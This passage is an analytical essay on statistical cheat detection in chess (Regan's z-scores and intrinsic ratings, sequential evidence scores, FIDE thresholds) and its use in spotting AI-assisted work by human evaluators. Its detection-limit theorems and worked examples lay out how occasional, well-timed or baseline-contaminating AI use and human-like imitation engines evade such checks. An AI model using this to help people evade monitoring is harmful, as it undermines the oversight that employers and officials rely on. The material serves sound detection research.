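Dropping from +0.20 to 0 costs 0.18 on this scale, and dropping from +1.20 to +1.00 costs about 0.10.

The model then converts each loss into the probability that a player of a given strength chooses that move:

$$p_i = p_1^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the best move, which has zero loss and an exponent of 1. A worse move has a larger exponent, which gives it a lower probability because $p_1$ is below 1.

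Two parameters describe the player. The sensitivity $s$ governs how well the player notices small differences between moves, and a lower value is better. The consistency $c$ governs how reliably the player avoids large mistakes, and a higher value is better. Regan associates a low $s$ with Anatoly Karpov, who was famous for exploiting tiny advantages, and a high $c$ with Mikhail Tal, who played well in chaotic tactical positions.

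In a position with three reasonable moves, the scaled losses might be 0, 0.05 and 0.40. With $s = 0.10$ and $c = 0.5$, which are close to the values for a player rated 2400, the exponents are 1, 2.03 and 7.39. No formula gives $p_1$ directly, so the computer tries values until the three probabilities add up to 1, which happens when $p_1$ is about 0.61. The last column repeats the calculation for a player rated 1600, with $s = 0.168$ and $c = 0.436$.

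| Move | Scaled loss | Probability, about 2400 | Probability, 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Slightly worse | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Mistake | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The stronger player finds the best move only a little more often but makes the mistake about a third as often. A match count uses only the top row, so it is a crude measure of skill.

The formula is unusual in raising $p_1$ to a power. Economists who model choices normally multiply $p_1$ by a factor that shrinks as the loss grows. Regan (2024) reports in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* that the standard version badly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves, while the power version underestimates them only slightly.

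The values of $s$ and $c$ come from real games. Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players had ratings close to 2700, 2600 and so on down to 1600, with thousands of positions at each level. They then looked for the parameters that best reproduced how often players chose the best move, the second-best and so on. Some results for games from 2006 to 2009:

| Rating | $s$ | $c$ | Matches, predicted / actual | Average scaled loss, predicted / actual |
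|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% / 56.3% | 0.056 / 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% / 51.8% | 0.072 / 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% / 46.1% | 0.110 / 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% / 42.9% | 0.133 / 0.137 |

The model fits well, though it predicts slightly better play from weaker players than they actually produce. This error favours the accused, because a performance has to be stronger to look suspicious.

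Regan has since retrained the model on face-to-face games from 2010 to 2019 and added a parameter for moves that look good at first but turn out badly on deeper analysis. In about 15% of positions, the model can now predict that a player will probably choose a particular inferior move over the best one. A neural network might predict somewhat better, but Regan accepts that loss because he thinks neural methods are brittle. He also wants to be able to explain each result, and an accused player can check the model's arithmetic.

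### From predictions to a z-score

Once the model has a probability for every move, the test itself is simple. Let $r_i$ be the predicted chance that the player matches the engine in position $i$. The expected number of matches is the sum of these chances, and the z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the player exceeded it:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed matches} - \sum r_i}{\sqrt{\sum r_i(1-r_i)}}$$

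Suppose a player faces 200 positions, each with a 55% predicted chance of a match, and matches 132 times. The expected number of matches is 110 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 7.0$, so $z = 22/7.0 \approx 3.1$. An honest player would match at least this often in about one of every 1,100 such samples.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 positions had only one sensible move, so a match there was practically certain. The expected number of matches rises to $40 + 160 \times 0.55 = 128$, the standard deviation falls to 6.3, and the same 132 matches give a z-score of only 0.6. The full test clears players flagged by the screening in this way.

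The formula assumes that whether one move matches the engine's choice is independent of whether other moves do, which is not quite true. A player may follow a plan for several moves, and if the engine's choices fit the same plan, the matches cluster. To estimate the effect, Regan assembled millions of artificial players from pieces of real games and measured how widely their scores spread. He found he had to lower the raw z-scores by 10–15%. In the example, the z-score falls from 3.1 to 2.7 or 2.8, and a result expected once in 1,100 times becomes one expected about once in 250 to 400.

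Those odds describe how often honest players produce such a result. They are not the odds that this player cheated, as Regan stresses in his blog post *Littlewood's Law* (2013). A z-score of 3.1 is far below the level at which FIDE acts on statistics alone. Because the formula uses only totals, its result is the same whether the matches were spread evenly across games or all came in one.

Counting matches is only one of three tests that Regan runs. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) name all three and combine their results into one overall z-score:

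- Move-matching (MM) counts agreements with the engine's first choice, as above.
- Equal-top-value matching (EV) also counts a move that the engine rates exactly as highly as its first choice. Some 8–10% of positions have more than one best move, and it is an accident which of them the engine lists first.
- Average scaled difference (ASD) compares the player's average loss with the predicted one. In the three-move position above, the 2400 player's predicted loss is $0.37 \times 0.05 + 0.03 \times 0.40$, or about 0.03 pawns, and the 1600 player's is about 0.05.

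ASD catches some players whom MM and EV miss. Someone who always takes the engine's second choice in quiet positions will have an ordinary match rate but an unusually small average loss. MM and EV count mostly the same moves, so high scores on both are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

Independent evidence can strengthen a case considerably. Unusual timing or window-switching on a chess site, for example, can be given its own z-score. If two sources of evidence are independent and deserve equal weight, Regan adds their z-scores and divides by $\sqrt{2}$, so two scores of 3.5 combine to 4.95. Data companies that monitor their evaluators' computers could combine scores for work quality and computer logs in the same way, provided they knew what honest evaluators' logs look like.

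### Estimating skill from the moves

The z-score test takes the player's rating as given and checks whether the moves fit it. The same model can also estimate a rating from the moves. This estimate, called an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR), is closer to what an employer wants to know about an evaluator's skill.

The method in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) begins by finding the $s$ and $c$ that best fit the player's own moves. The model then calculates the average loss that a player with those parameters would be expected to have on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. Everyone thus sits the same imaginary exam, whatever positions they really faced. A straight line fitted to players of known rating converts the expected loss, $AE$, into a number on the Elo scale:

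$$\text{IPR} = 3571 - 15413 \times AE$$

An expected loss of 0.0749 pawns gives 2417, for example, and perfect play gives 3571.

The 1979 "Tournament of Stars" in Montreal shows both what the model's projections add to match counts and how little they can prove. Karpov and Tal shared first place with 12 points from 18 games each. Tal had the highest match rate of the ten players (61.6%) and Karpov had the lowest (49.9%), so ranking by match rate would have put the reigning world champion last. But the model projected only 51.0% for Karpov and 56.8% for Tal, because the best move was harder to single out in the positions Karpov faced.

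Regan's IPRs for the event are 2625 ± 155 for Karpov and 2730 ± 185 for Tal. Their official ratings, 2705 and 2615, were in the opposite order, but both fall within the margins. Karpov's range spans 310 points, and a player who was that much stronger than an opponent would score about 86% against them. So the moves from 18 games against some of the best players in the world aren't enough to tell which of the two joint winners played better, or whether Karpov played like a champion or an ordinary grandmaster.

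The error shrinks slowly as data accumulate. In these examples from the *Compendium*, the narrower margin is the model's estimate of two standard deviations. The wider margin is 1.4 times as large because Regan's early checks suggested that the model's margins were too narrow.

| Sample | Moves analysed | IPR | Model's margin | Wider margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinitz, 1876 match | 199 | 2266 | ±330 | ±460 |
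| Fischer, 1972 world championship | 680 | 2650 | ±155 | ±217 |
| Wijk aan Zee 2012, all players | 6,092 | 2723 | ±42 | ±59 |
| Strongest tournaments from 1996 to 2012, combined | 51,962 | 2742 | ±15 | ±20 |

Cutting the error by a factor of three takes about nine times as many moves, so bringing Karpov's ±155 down to ±50 would take around 170 games. Regan and Biswas note in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* that a professional may play only 50 serious games a year. At that rate, 170 games would take more than three years, and the player's strength may well change in that time.

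In a single event, a player's IPR can also differ widely from the rating their results imply. At the 2011 Canadian Open, a player named Benjamin scored like someone rated 2688, but his moves gave an IPR of 2411. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, who report these figures in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, suspect that the model may undervalue aggressive players, because it measures how well players handle the problems they face and gives no credit for the problems they set their opponents. Regan still had a similar reservation in 2024.

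Detecting an engine is much easier than measuring a person's skill. Stockfish has a rating of around 3500, so if a 2000-rated player copies it for a whole tournament, an estimate with a margin of ±200 is precise enough to show the difference. But an employer choosing between a competent evaluator and a mediocre one needs to detect a gap more like that between 2400 and 2200, and 200 decisions are too few for that. An IPR also can't be used to determine whose skill it measures. If an engine chose the moves, the IPR is an accurate estimate of the engine's strength, or of the mixture of engine and player.

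### What a version for evaluators would need

Regan's model treats chess positions as multiple-choice questions, so Regan and Biswas could compare it in detail with the statistics of exams. A data company could in principle compute a z-score for an evaluator's marks. Here $r_i$ would be the predicted chance that someone of the evaluator's skill marks item $i$ correctly.

The predictions would require knowing how difficult each item is. Regan illustrates why with his own exams, which he designs so that 90% earns an A. About a fifth of the questions are at A level, and a student who gets 60% of those right is on course for an A, although 60% on the whole exam would be a C. Similarly, an evaluator who is right 60% of the time may be excellent or poor, depending on the difficulty of the items the company sends them.

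Chess gets its difficulties almost for free, since the engine's scores show whether one move stands out or five are nearly equal. For most grading tasks there is no such list of scores, so someone would have to measure difficulty by trying the items on people. The standard tool is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. In its simplest form, it gives a person of ability $\theta$ facing an item of difficulty $b_i$ the following chance of being right:

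$$r_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}}$$

Apart from the units, this is the Elo formula with the item in place of the opponent. It needs a fair number of people to answer each item, which is expensive when they are doctors and each answer takes an hour.

Even in chess the difficulty measure is imperfect. In two top-level tournaments from 2024 that Regan examined, the players' average rating was 2627, but the moves they made within five seconds matched a rating well over 3000, and those that took ten minutes or more matched a rating of about 2200. Presumably the players moved quickly when the right move was easy to see and thought longest about positions they found hard, and the model did not fully allow for the difference. A company that checked only its evaluators' quick decisions could similarly overestimate their skill or wrongly suspect them of cheating.

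The next requirement is a trusted scorer, which doesn't have to be infallible. A set of slides also titled *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* says that a scorer 200 to 400 Elo points stronger than the people it judges is enough. The engine in the 2011 study was only about as strong as a good grandmaster at the search depth used. For evaluators, the scorer might be a panel of senior experts, an answer that someone has checked by experiment, or an AI model in fields where models reliably beat the people being judged.

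The usefulness of these methods also depends on the kind of work the overseer does. A rater who picks the better of two answers can only be right or wrong, so a test based on average loss adds little unless someone has established how much better one answer is than the other. Marking answers out of ten is closer to chess because errors vary in size. If the correct mark is 8, a 7 is a small error and a 2 is a large one. This model can't be applied to people who write rubrics, because they invent their own criteria and there is no fixed list of options to assign probabilities to.

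The hardest requirement to meet is a rating earned without help. In chess, the test's parameters come from the player's Elo rating, and FIDE defines a suspicious z-score as a deviation from the fair play projected for someone of comparable rating. For an evaluator, the equivalent would usually be an accuracy record built up at home with no one watching.

### When the baseline already contains AI help

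Suppose an evaluator marks 70% of items correctly alone and 90% with an AI, and all items are equally difficult. One month she uses the AI throughout and marks 180 of 200 items correctly. Whether this result looks suspicious depends on how she built up her earlier record.

| Earlier work behind the baseline | Predicted accuracy | Expected correct | z-score for 180 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided | 70% | 140 | 6.2 |
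| Half with AI | 80% | 160 | 3.5 |
| All with AI | 90% | 180 | 0 |

If her record is honest, the assisted month stands out clearly. If she has used the AI since her first day, that month looks normal, and a month of working alone would stand out instead, because she would get only about 140 right, for a z-score of −9.4. An investigator might conclude that she had become careless or that someone else was using her account.

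The z-score of 6.2 in the top row is also too high, because the calculation treats the 70% as exact. If the 70% was estimated from only 200 earlier items, it is as uncertain as the new result, and the z-score drops to about 4.4.

Someone who understands the test can also contaminate the baseline on purpose. A reader commenting on *Littlewood's Law* in 2013 imagined a player who trains a chess program on his own games and has it raise his level of play gradually. His rating would rise along with the quality of his moves, so no single tournament would look odd. Regan replied that this was a clever thought and that his own model could be developed to do exactly that. An evaluator could use a simpler method, asking a chatbot about one item in ten this month and two in ten the next, which would look like someone learning the job.

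Real learning can cause the opposite error, a false accusation. During the pandemic, official ratings stopped changing while many young players kept improving at home. When they returned to the board, they played much better than their ratings implied, and a test that relied on those ratings would have wrongly accused some of them. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, calls estimating their true growth his most important scientific role since the pandemic began. He used a rough formula for how fast young players improve, and had to revise it for preteens and again for players rated above 2000. Evaluators also improve with practice, but no comparable formula exists for them. The company would penalize evaluators for getting better if it rarely updated their baselines, but frequent updates would let gradual cheating pass as improvement.

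AI help can also distort the estimated difficulty of items. Suppose unaided experts get an item right 60% of the time and people using AI do so 95% of the time. If a third of the calibration group secretly uses AI, roughly the share reported in studies of text-heavy crowd work, the company will record a success rate of about 72%. Honest evaluators will then seem slightly below the expert standard on that item, and AI-assisted work will seem less unusual than it is.

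Chess researchers could avoid this because they had more than a century of games played before engines were good enough to help. Regan and Haworth fitted their parameters separately to games from 1976–1979 and found nearly the same values at each rating as in 2006–2009. For some evaluation tasks, such as summarising medical abstracts, there are human answers from before ChatGPT. Grading the output of current AI models is mostly too new for such records to exist, so a company would have to calibrate its items on people it had watched.

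## How little help is needed, and when the work cannot reveal it

An expected-performance model will catch a weak player who copies an engine for a whole tournament, but a more careful cheat uses the engine once or twice per game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) used games between programs to measure how much such a player could gain. Keren weakened two copies of the engine Stockfish to an Elo rating of 1500, a little above beginner level, and let full-strength Stockfish (3190) replace a few of White's moves. Each average score comes from a million games.

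| Engine moves per game | Average score for White | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | – |
| Five, at random moments | 0.585 | about 50 |
| One, well timed | 0.71 | about 150 |
| Two, well timed | 0.82 | about 260 |

The last column applies the Elo formula to the scores and subtracts the few points White gains by moving first. Timing matters far more than the number of moves, since one well-timed move was worth about three times as much as five random ones.

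People would probably gain less, because they more often waste a good position. Keren checked this against Lichess games between players rated about 1500. From positions at move 30 that should have been worth 0.75 of a point, the weakened engines scored 0.81 and the people 0.64. The average gap was about 0.08, and subtracting it from 0.71 gives a lower estimate of 0.63 for a person with one well-timed move, or about 85 Elo points. The true figure could be lower still, because the gap was wider in better positions, which an engine move tends to produce. Strong players also blunder less than 1500-rated players, so a single move may be worth that much to them less often.

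Counting matches with the engine would hardly detect help on this scale. If a player has a 45% chance of matching the engine in each of 270 positions, thirty from each of nine games, the standard deviation is about 8 matches. One engine move per game adds at most 9 matches, which raises the z-score by at most 1.1, and about one honest player in seven gets a z-score of 1.1 or higher by luck. A test based on average loss might do a little better, since well-timed engine moves prevent large mistakes, but honest players vary a lot in how many large mistakes they make. Officials often need other evidence. The 2024 case against the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko, for example, rested mainly on a phone found in a toilet.

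### What a total leaves out

The z-score uses only totals, so it doesn't depend on which positions the matches came in. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) gives a short proof. Redistributing a player's good and bad moves in any way among the same positions leaves the observed number of matches unchanged, because the number of good moves is the same. The predicted number also stays the same, because it depends only on the positions. The z-score therefore can't change, and neither can the average loss.

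Suppose a player faces five easy positions, each with an 80% predicted chance of a match, and five hard ones, each with a 20% chance. The predicted total is 5 matches. An honest player might match in four easy positions and one hard one. Nobody matches in all five hard positions and none of the easy ones, but a player who did would also have a total of 5 and a z-score of 0.

Turk and Polson's remedy is a measure that depends on the order of events:

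$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t q_t\,(c_{t-1} - c_{t+1})$$

Here $q_t$ is the quality of the player's move $t$, and $c_{t-1}$ and $c_{t+1}$ are the difficulties of the positions immediately before and after it. The bracket is positive when the game is getting easier, so $A$ is large when the best moves come right after a difficult position. For an honest player, who plays worse when positions are harder, $A$ averages about zero. Turk and Polson combine $A$ with five similar measures for other pairs of quantities, such as difficulty and the running count of engine matches.

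A detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen assisted game a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against a simulated player who had a little help on every move, a detector based on totals had an AUROC of 1.00, while an order-sensitive detector had only 0.59. Against a player whose totals exactly equalled an honest player's, the totals-based detector had 0.49 and the order-sensitive one 0.95. A detector combining the two had 0.99 against the first player and 0.94 against the second.

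The proof is correct, but a simpler repair may solve much of the same problem. In the example with ten positions, an official could calculate a separate z-score for the five hard ones. The predicted number of matches for those five is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so five matches give a z-score of about 4.5. This calculation uses each position's difficulty and ignores the order.

It is also unclear why anyone would cheat in the way the proof describes. To keep the totals the same, the player must offset every engine move in a hard position with a bad move in an easy one, so the average loss doesn't change and the player probably gains little. Real cheats presumably play the easy positions normally and accept a small rise in their totals, which is hard to notice for the reasons already given.

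### A score that officials can check after every game

Turk and Polson also address how false alarms accumulate with repeated testing. If officials test each new game separately with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest player has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 games. Testing only once, at the end, avoids this, but a tournament may want to act sooner.

Their solution is a running evidence score that starts at 1. After each game, the software works out how unusual the game was compared with the player's honest games, and converts the result into a factor. A game so odd that only 1% of honest games would match it multiplies the score by 4.45. A perfectly ordinary game multiplies it by 0.64. Turk and Polson chose the conversion so that for an honest player the factor averages no more than 1, which makes the score behave like the fortune of a gambler who bets against the player's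 honesty at fair or slightly unfavourable odds. Such a fortune rarely grows large. If $E_n$ is the score after $n$ games and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that officials will tolerate, then for an honest player

$$P\!\left(E_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for any } n\right) \le \alpha$$

With a threshold of 100, an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever being flagged, no matter how many games are played or how often officials check the score. None of 400 simulated honest players reached the threshold. In one simulated match with heavy assistance, the score passed 100 after the tenth game. Most of the growth came from two very unusual games, each of which multiplied the score by nearly 18.

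Like the z-score, the guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. Turk and Polson warn that a player who has improved or changed openings may look suspicious without having cheated. The basic version also treats games as independent, although fatigue or good form can affect several games in a row.

The guarantee also says nothing about how many cheats the score will miss. Turk and Polson estimated this with simulated players who had help on a fixed number of their 40 moves in each game:

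| Assisted moves per game | Chance of a flag within 40 games |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | almost none |
| 8 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1.00 |

In Keren's engine games, two well-timed moves were worth about 260 Elo points. This test would be very unlikely to flag a player who took two engine moves per game. Turk and Polson themselves say that a score below the threshold is "emphatically not evidence of innocence".

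### How far the result depends on a delay

These power figures come from a simulation that draws random numbers for difficulty and uses formulas to turn them into numbers for move quality, without any chess positions. In the formula for assisted moves, quality rises one move *after* a hard position, which Turk and Polson describe as the lag of consulting an engine. But a player who asks an engine about a hard position gets a good move for that position, not for the next one.

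The measure $A$ depends heavily on this delay. If the good moves come in the hard positions themselves, $q_t$ rises and falls with $c_t$. In the simulation, a position's difficulty is as closely related to the previous position's difficulty as to the next one's, so the two terms in the bracket then cancel on average and $A$ is about zero, as it is for an honest player. The other five measures might catch some of these players, but they added almost nothing in a check with the delay in place, where the AUROC was 0.624 with all six measures and 0.619 with $A$ alone.

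The exact figures in the table therefore shouldn't be applied to real chess, where the test might well perform worse. The finding that a few assisted moves in forty are very hard to detect is more reliable, because it does not depend on the delay and the simple match count leads to the same conclusion.

For evaluators, order probably matters even less, since the answers they grade are usually unrelated and come in no particular order. Splitting the answers by difficulty is more promising. Suppose an evaluator grades 200 answers, of which 180 are easy (she gets 95% right without help) and 20 are hard (she gets 30% right). She asks an AI about only the hard ones and gets 18 of them right instead of 6. The z-score is 3.4 for the whole batch but 5.9 for the hard answers alone. The split therefore makes selective use easier to spot, provided the company knows the correct grades and has a trustworthy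 record of her unaided performance on hard answers.

### A limit on every test of the work

Better statistics can't solve the problem completely. If assisted and unaided work have the same distribution, meaning that every possible result is equally likely either way, then no test of the work can beat chance. Usually the distributions differ a little, and statisticians measure the difference with the total variation distance:

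$$TV = \max_E \left|P_{\text{AI}}(E) - P_{\text{human}}(E)\right|$$

Here $E$ is any set of possible results, and the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no results in common.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

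$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

If $TV = 0.1$, the AUROC of even the best detector is at most $0.5 + 0.1 - 0.005 = 0.595$. The bound was meant for written text, but it holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to grades and to clicks on "approve". Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses the limit as an error rate: if half of the work involves AI, the best possible test is wrong with probability $(1 - TV)/2$. At $TV = 0.1$ that is 45%, against 50% for a coin toss.

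A made-up example shows how little evidence a single mark gives. Suppose honest evaluators would give a certain answer 6 out of 10 with probability 30%, 7 with probability 50% and 8 with probability 20%. An AI would give the same marks with probabilities of 20%, 55% and 25%. The largest gap is for the set "7 or 8", which has a probability of 80% for the AI and 70% for honest evaluators, so $TV = 0.1$. A company that suspected everyone who gave a 7 or an 8 would catch 80% of the AI marks and accuse 70% of the honest evaluators. The best possible AUROC here is 0.56, a little below the bound.

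Detection is even harder when employers want very few false accusations, as they normally do. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the share of AI work a test catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $TV$. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and $TV$ is 0.1, the test catches at most 11% of AI work. In the example with the marks, the best test with a 1% false-alarm rate flags one in twenty of the 8s at random and catches 1.25% of the AI marks.

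### When small differences add up

Chakraborty and colleagues wrote their paper largely as a reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. They accept the bound but point out that it concerns a single sample. If a detector can examine many samples from the same source, small differences accumulate, and the distance between the two distributions of whole collections approaches 1. The number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$ grows like

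$$n \sim \frac{1}{TV^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving the distance therefore requires about four times as many samples. This formula assumes independent samples, and their version for dependent samples requires more. In one of their experiments, with language models of the time, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 for one passage of text to 0.97 for two.

The two results don't conflict, and Schnell makes the same point. Which matters more to an employer depends on how much work there is to examine and how much of it involved AI. In the example with the marks, suppose that every answer is like the one above and the company counts how often an evaluator gives a 7 or an 8. The table shows how many marks the company needs for a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of catching an AI user.

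| Share of marks from the AI | Chance of a 7 or 8 | Marks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | about 250 |
| Half | 75% | about 1,050 |
| One in ten | 71% | about 27,000 |

At 40 marks a day, the company would need a little over a week to catch someone who always uses the AI, and nearly three years to catch someone who uses it for one answer in ten. Mixing in honest work shrinks the distance in proportion to the AI's share, and the number of marks needed grows with the inverse square of the distance. A theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives the same inverse-square relationship for machine text with a human-like component. Occasional use for the hardest answers, the evaluator's version of Keren's well-timed move, is therefore difficult to detect from marks unless the company also knows how hard the answers were.

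More samples don't help if the two distributions are identical, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge. Some work, such as a screening essay or a single long report, provides only one sample. An evaluator who knows about the test can also deliberately bring the distributions closer, for instance by changing a few of the AI's marks.

A more serious problem is that the table assumes the company knows this evaluator's rate when working alone, which is a 7 or an 8 exactly 70% of the time. Some honest evaluators give these marks slightly more often. One whose natural rate is 71% produces the same counts as one with a rate of 70% who uses the AI for every tenth answer. Collecting more marks makes the company surer that the rate is 71%, but can't show whether the AI caused it.

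Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, calculated how this kind of variety limits detection when a university judges a single essay without knowing how each student writes. Some students naturally write much like an AI. Suppose 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05 of the AI, and the university wants a detector that catches 80% of AI essays. It must then falsely accuse at least $0.10 \times (0.80 - 0.05) = 7.5\%$ of honest students on average, or 750 in 10,000. If the university instead caps every student's false-alarm rate at 1%, and the student closest to the AI is at a distance of 0.05, it can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

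Garland chose these inputs for illustration, and nobody has measured the real values. But the argument doesn't depend on how good the AI is, so a better detector would not solve the problem. Garland also expects detection to be harder for tasks with a narrow format, such as a 500-word summary, because people and AI have less room to differ. They have far less room when the task is to give a mark out of ten.

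Garland suggests building a profile of each student from several submissions. An evaluator's employer could do the same, and would collect much more material in a year than a university would. But the early work may already contain AI help.

### Engines that play like people

Researchers have built some chess engines to play like people rather than to win, the best known being the Maia family. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), the original Maia was a set of nine models, each trained on the games of players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. The next version, Maia-2, is a single model with a setting for the player's rating. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's objective as matching human play at a given level, mistakes included. *Learning to Imitate with Less* adapts Maia-2 to imitate individual players from a small number of their games.

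*Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which was trained on fast games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. The usual measure of these models is how often they predict the move a person played. In a comparison in *Matilda* (2026), the larger version of Maia-3 predicted 52% of moves by players rated 900–1200 and 61% by players rated 2500–2800, compared with 49% and 52% for Maia-2. Another engine, *Otter* (2026), also uses the clock and the preceding moves. It predicted 55.2% of moves overall, against Maia-2's published 53.3%.

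These percentages don't rule out a convincing imitation, because predicting a player's moves and imitating the player are different tasks. If a player would choose either of two moves with equal probability, no model can predict the choice correctly more than half the time, but a model that also chose each move half the time would be a perfect imitation. Detection depends on the distance between the player's and the model's distributions of moves, which prediction accuracy doesn't measure.

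A human-like engine helps a chess cheat only if it plays better than the cheat does. A 1500-rated player who copies a perfect imitation of a 1500-rated player is undetectable but wins no more games than before. To win more, the player has to make better moves than their rating predicts, which is what Regan's test measures. But if the player copies a human-like engine set to 1700, the games contain no inhuman moves, and one tournament is not enough to establish a 200-point gap.

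Evaluators don't face this restriction. A company typically pays them by the hour or by the task, so they gain from an AI that saves them time even if its grades are no better than their own. An AI that perfectly imitated an evaluator's own grading would let them skip the work, even though it wouldn't improve their results as a chess cheat needs, and no test of grade quality could detect its use.

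### Can anyone tell an AI's labels from a person's?

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI can join a group of human annotators without changing how much the group agrees. They replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha measures agreement, like Cohen's kappa, but works for any number of annotators and allows for missing answers. They considered the original and modified groups equivalent if the difference in alpha was reliably smaller than a margin based on how much human groups differ from each other.

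| Task | People only | One person replaced by the AI | One person replaced by random labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, 19 people | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| Truthfulness of political statements, 43 people | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

The AI passed on film ratings ($p = 0.004$) but not on political statements ($p = 0.155$). Failing this test means that He and colleagues could not establish equivalence, not that anyone could have picked out the AI. On the political statements, the group's average agreement was slightly higher with the AI than without it.

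The people hardly agreed with one another on either task, which limits what the experiment can show. On the political statements, even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, much less than the margin. A measure that barely distinguishes a person's labels from random ones can't show much about whether an AI blends in. The AI also tended to choose the middle category over "true" and "false" more than people did, so equal agreement doesn't imply that the total variation distance is zero. A company might have noticed this tendency by checking how often each annotator used each label, although a cautious person could have the same habit.

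Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used newer models and more careful readers. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in the field, classified every text separately, and so did 13 AI models and a pool of 165 crowd workers. Every model except an older, weaker one agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed mostly about the same texts that divided the students, which suggests that many disagreements came from ambiguous texts or instructions.

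The models agreed with the students much more than the crowd workers did. A company that compared its annotators with trusted experts and investigated those who disagreed most would therefore tend to investigate honest crowd workers and pass people who copied a recent model. But these were yes-or-no labels, about the least informative kind of work an evaluator can submit. Evaluators who explain their grades or write rubrics leave more evidence. Even if people and models agree with experts equally often, they may differ in other ways, such as in particular mistakes that AI models make and people rarely do.

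When the finished work contains too little information, an employer can collect other evidence. Schnell describes a teacher who asks a student why she chose a particular example, or has her rework the argument under a new assumption. The limit still applies to the answers, but the teacher can choose questions that someone who did the work would probably answer differently from someone who didn't. A company could similarly ask an evaluator to defend a grade, or change one step in a solution and ask how the grade should change. These questions are much more useful under supervision, because an evaluator working from home could pass them to the same AI.

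## Thresholds, base rates and the burden of proof

No statistical test of a person's work gives certainty, so chess officials must decide how much doubt to accept before banning a player, as must employers before firing an evaluator. FIDE has set numerical thresholds for this. Its current Fair Play Regulations took effect on 18 November 2024 and are apparently still in force. An ethics chamber relied on them in a July 2026 decision, FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), and ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026) mentions no change to them.

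### What FIDE has to prove

FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating, normally has to prove its case to "comfortable satisfaction", a standard from sports law. FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2020), a proposal to that year's congress, places this standard above a balance of probabilities and below proof beyond reasonable doubt, and adds that the seriousness of the allegation matters. *Anti Cheating Regulations 2018* (2018) used the same standard. In the case of Shevchenko's phone, FIDE's ethics panel concluded that he had tried to cheat, but was not comfortably satisfied that he had actually cheated.

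Statistical evidence can shift the burden of proof to the player. Regan's full test is the only method FIDE has approved so far. If it gives a player a z-score above 4.25 online or 5.00 over the board, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player must "show his or her innocence". The score can come from a single game, a series of games or several tournaments. These thresholds apply when FIDE has no other evidence. When it has other evidence, such as a phone or a witness, it can use a score of 2.50 or more as support.

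Under the same regulations, a complaint is dismissed as "manifestly unfounded" if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. This is compatible with the presumption, even though a z-score also measures how far someone has played above their rating, because Regan's test estimates how often honest players of that rating do equally well in such positions. A surprised opponent doesn't know this. FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024) shows that the word "unsupported", which makes the distinction clearer, is new.

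FIDE makes it an offence for players, officials or national federations to allege cheating, even in private, without acceptable grounds for a reasonable suspicion. However, a player may always report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during an event. An unfounded formal complaint can bring a warning. Severe or repeated cases can go to the ethics commission, and a typical severe case is one in which the accusation was posted on social media. Until 2024, FIDE explained this rule as a balance between the right to a level playing field and the right to privacy and reputation, in which only a real suspicion could limit privacy. It has since deleted this explanation, but the rule still applies.

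In July 2026, FIDE's ethics commission banned Kramnik, the player accused in 2006, for two years over his public statements about other players, with one year suspended. Алешин (2026) reported a week later in *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* that he had appealed.

### From complaint to judgment

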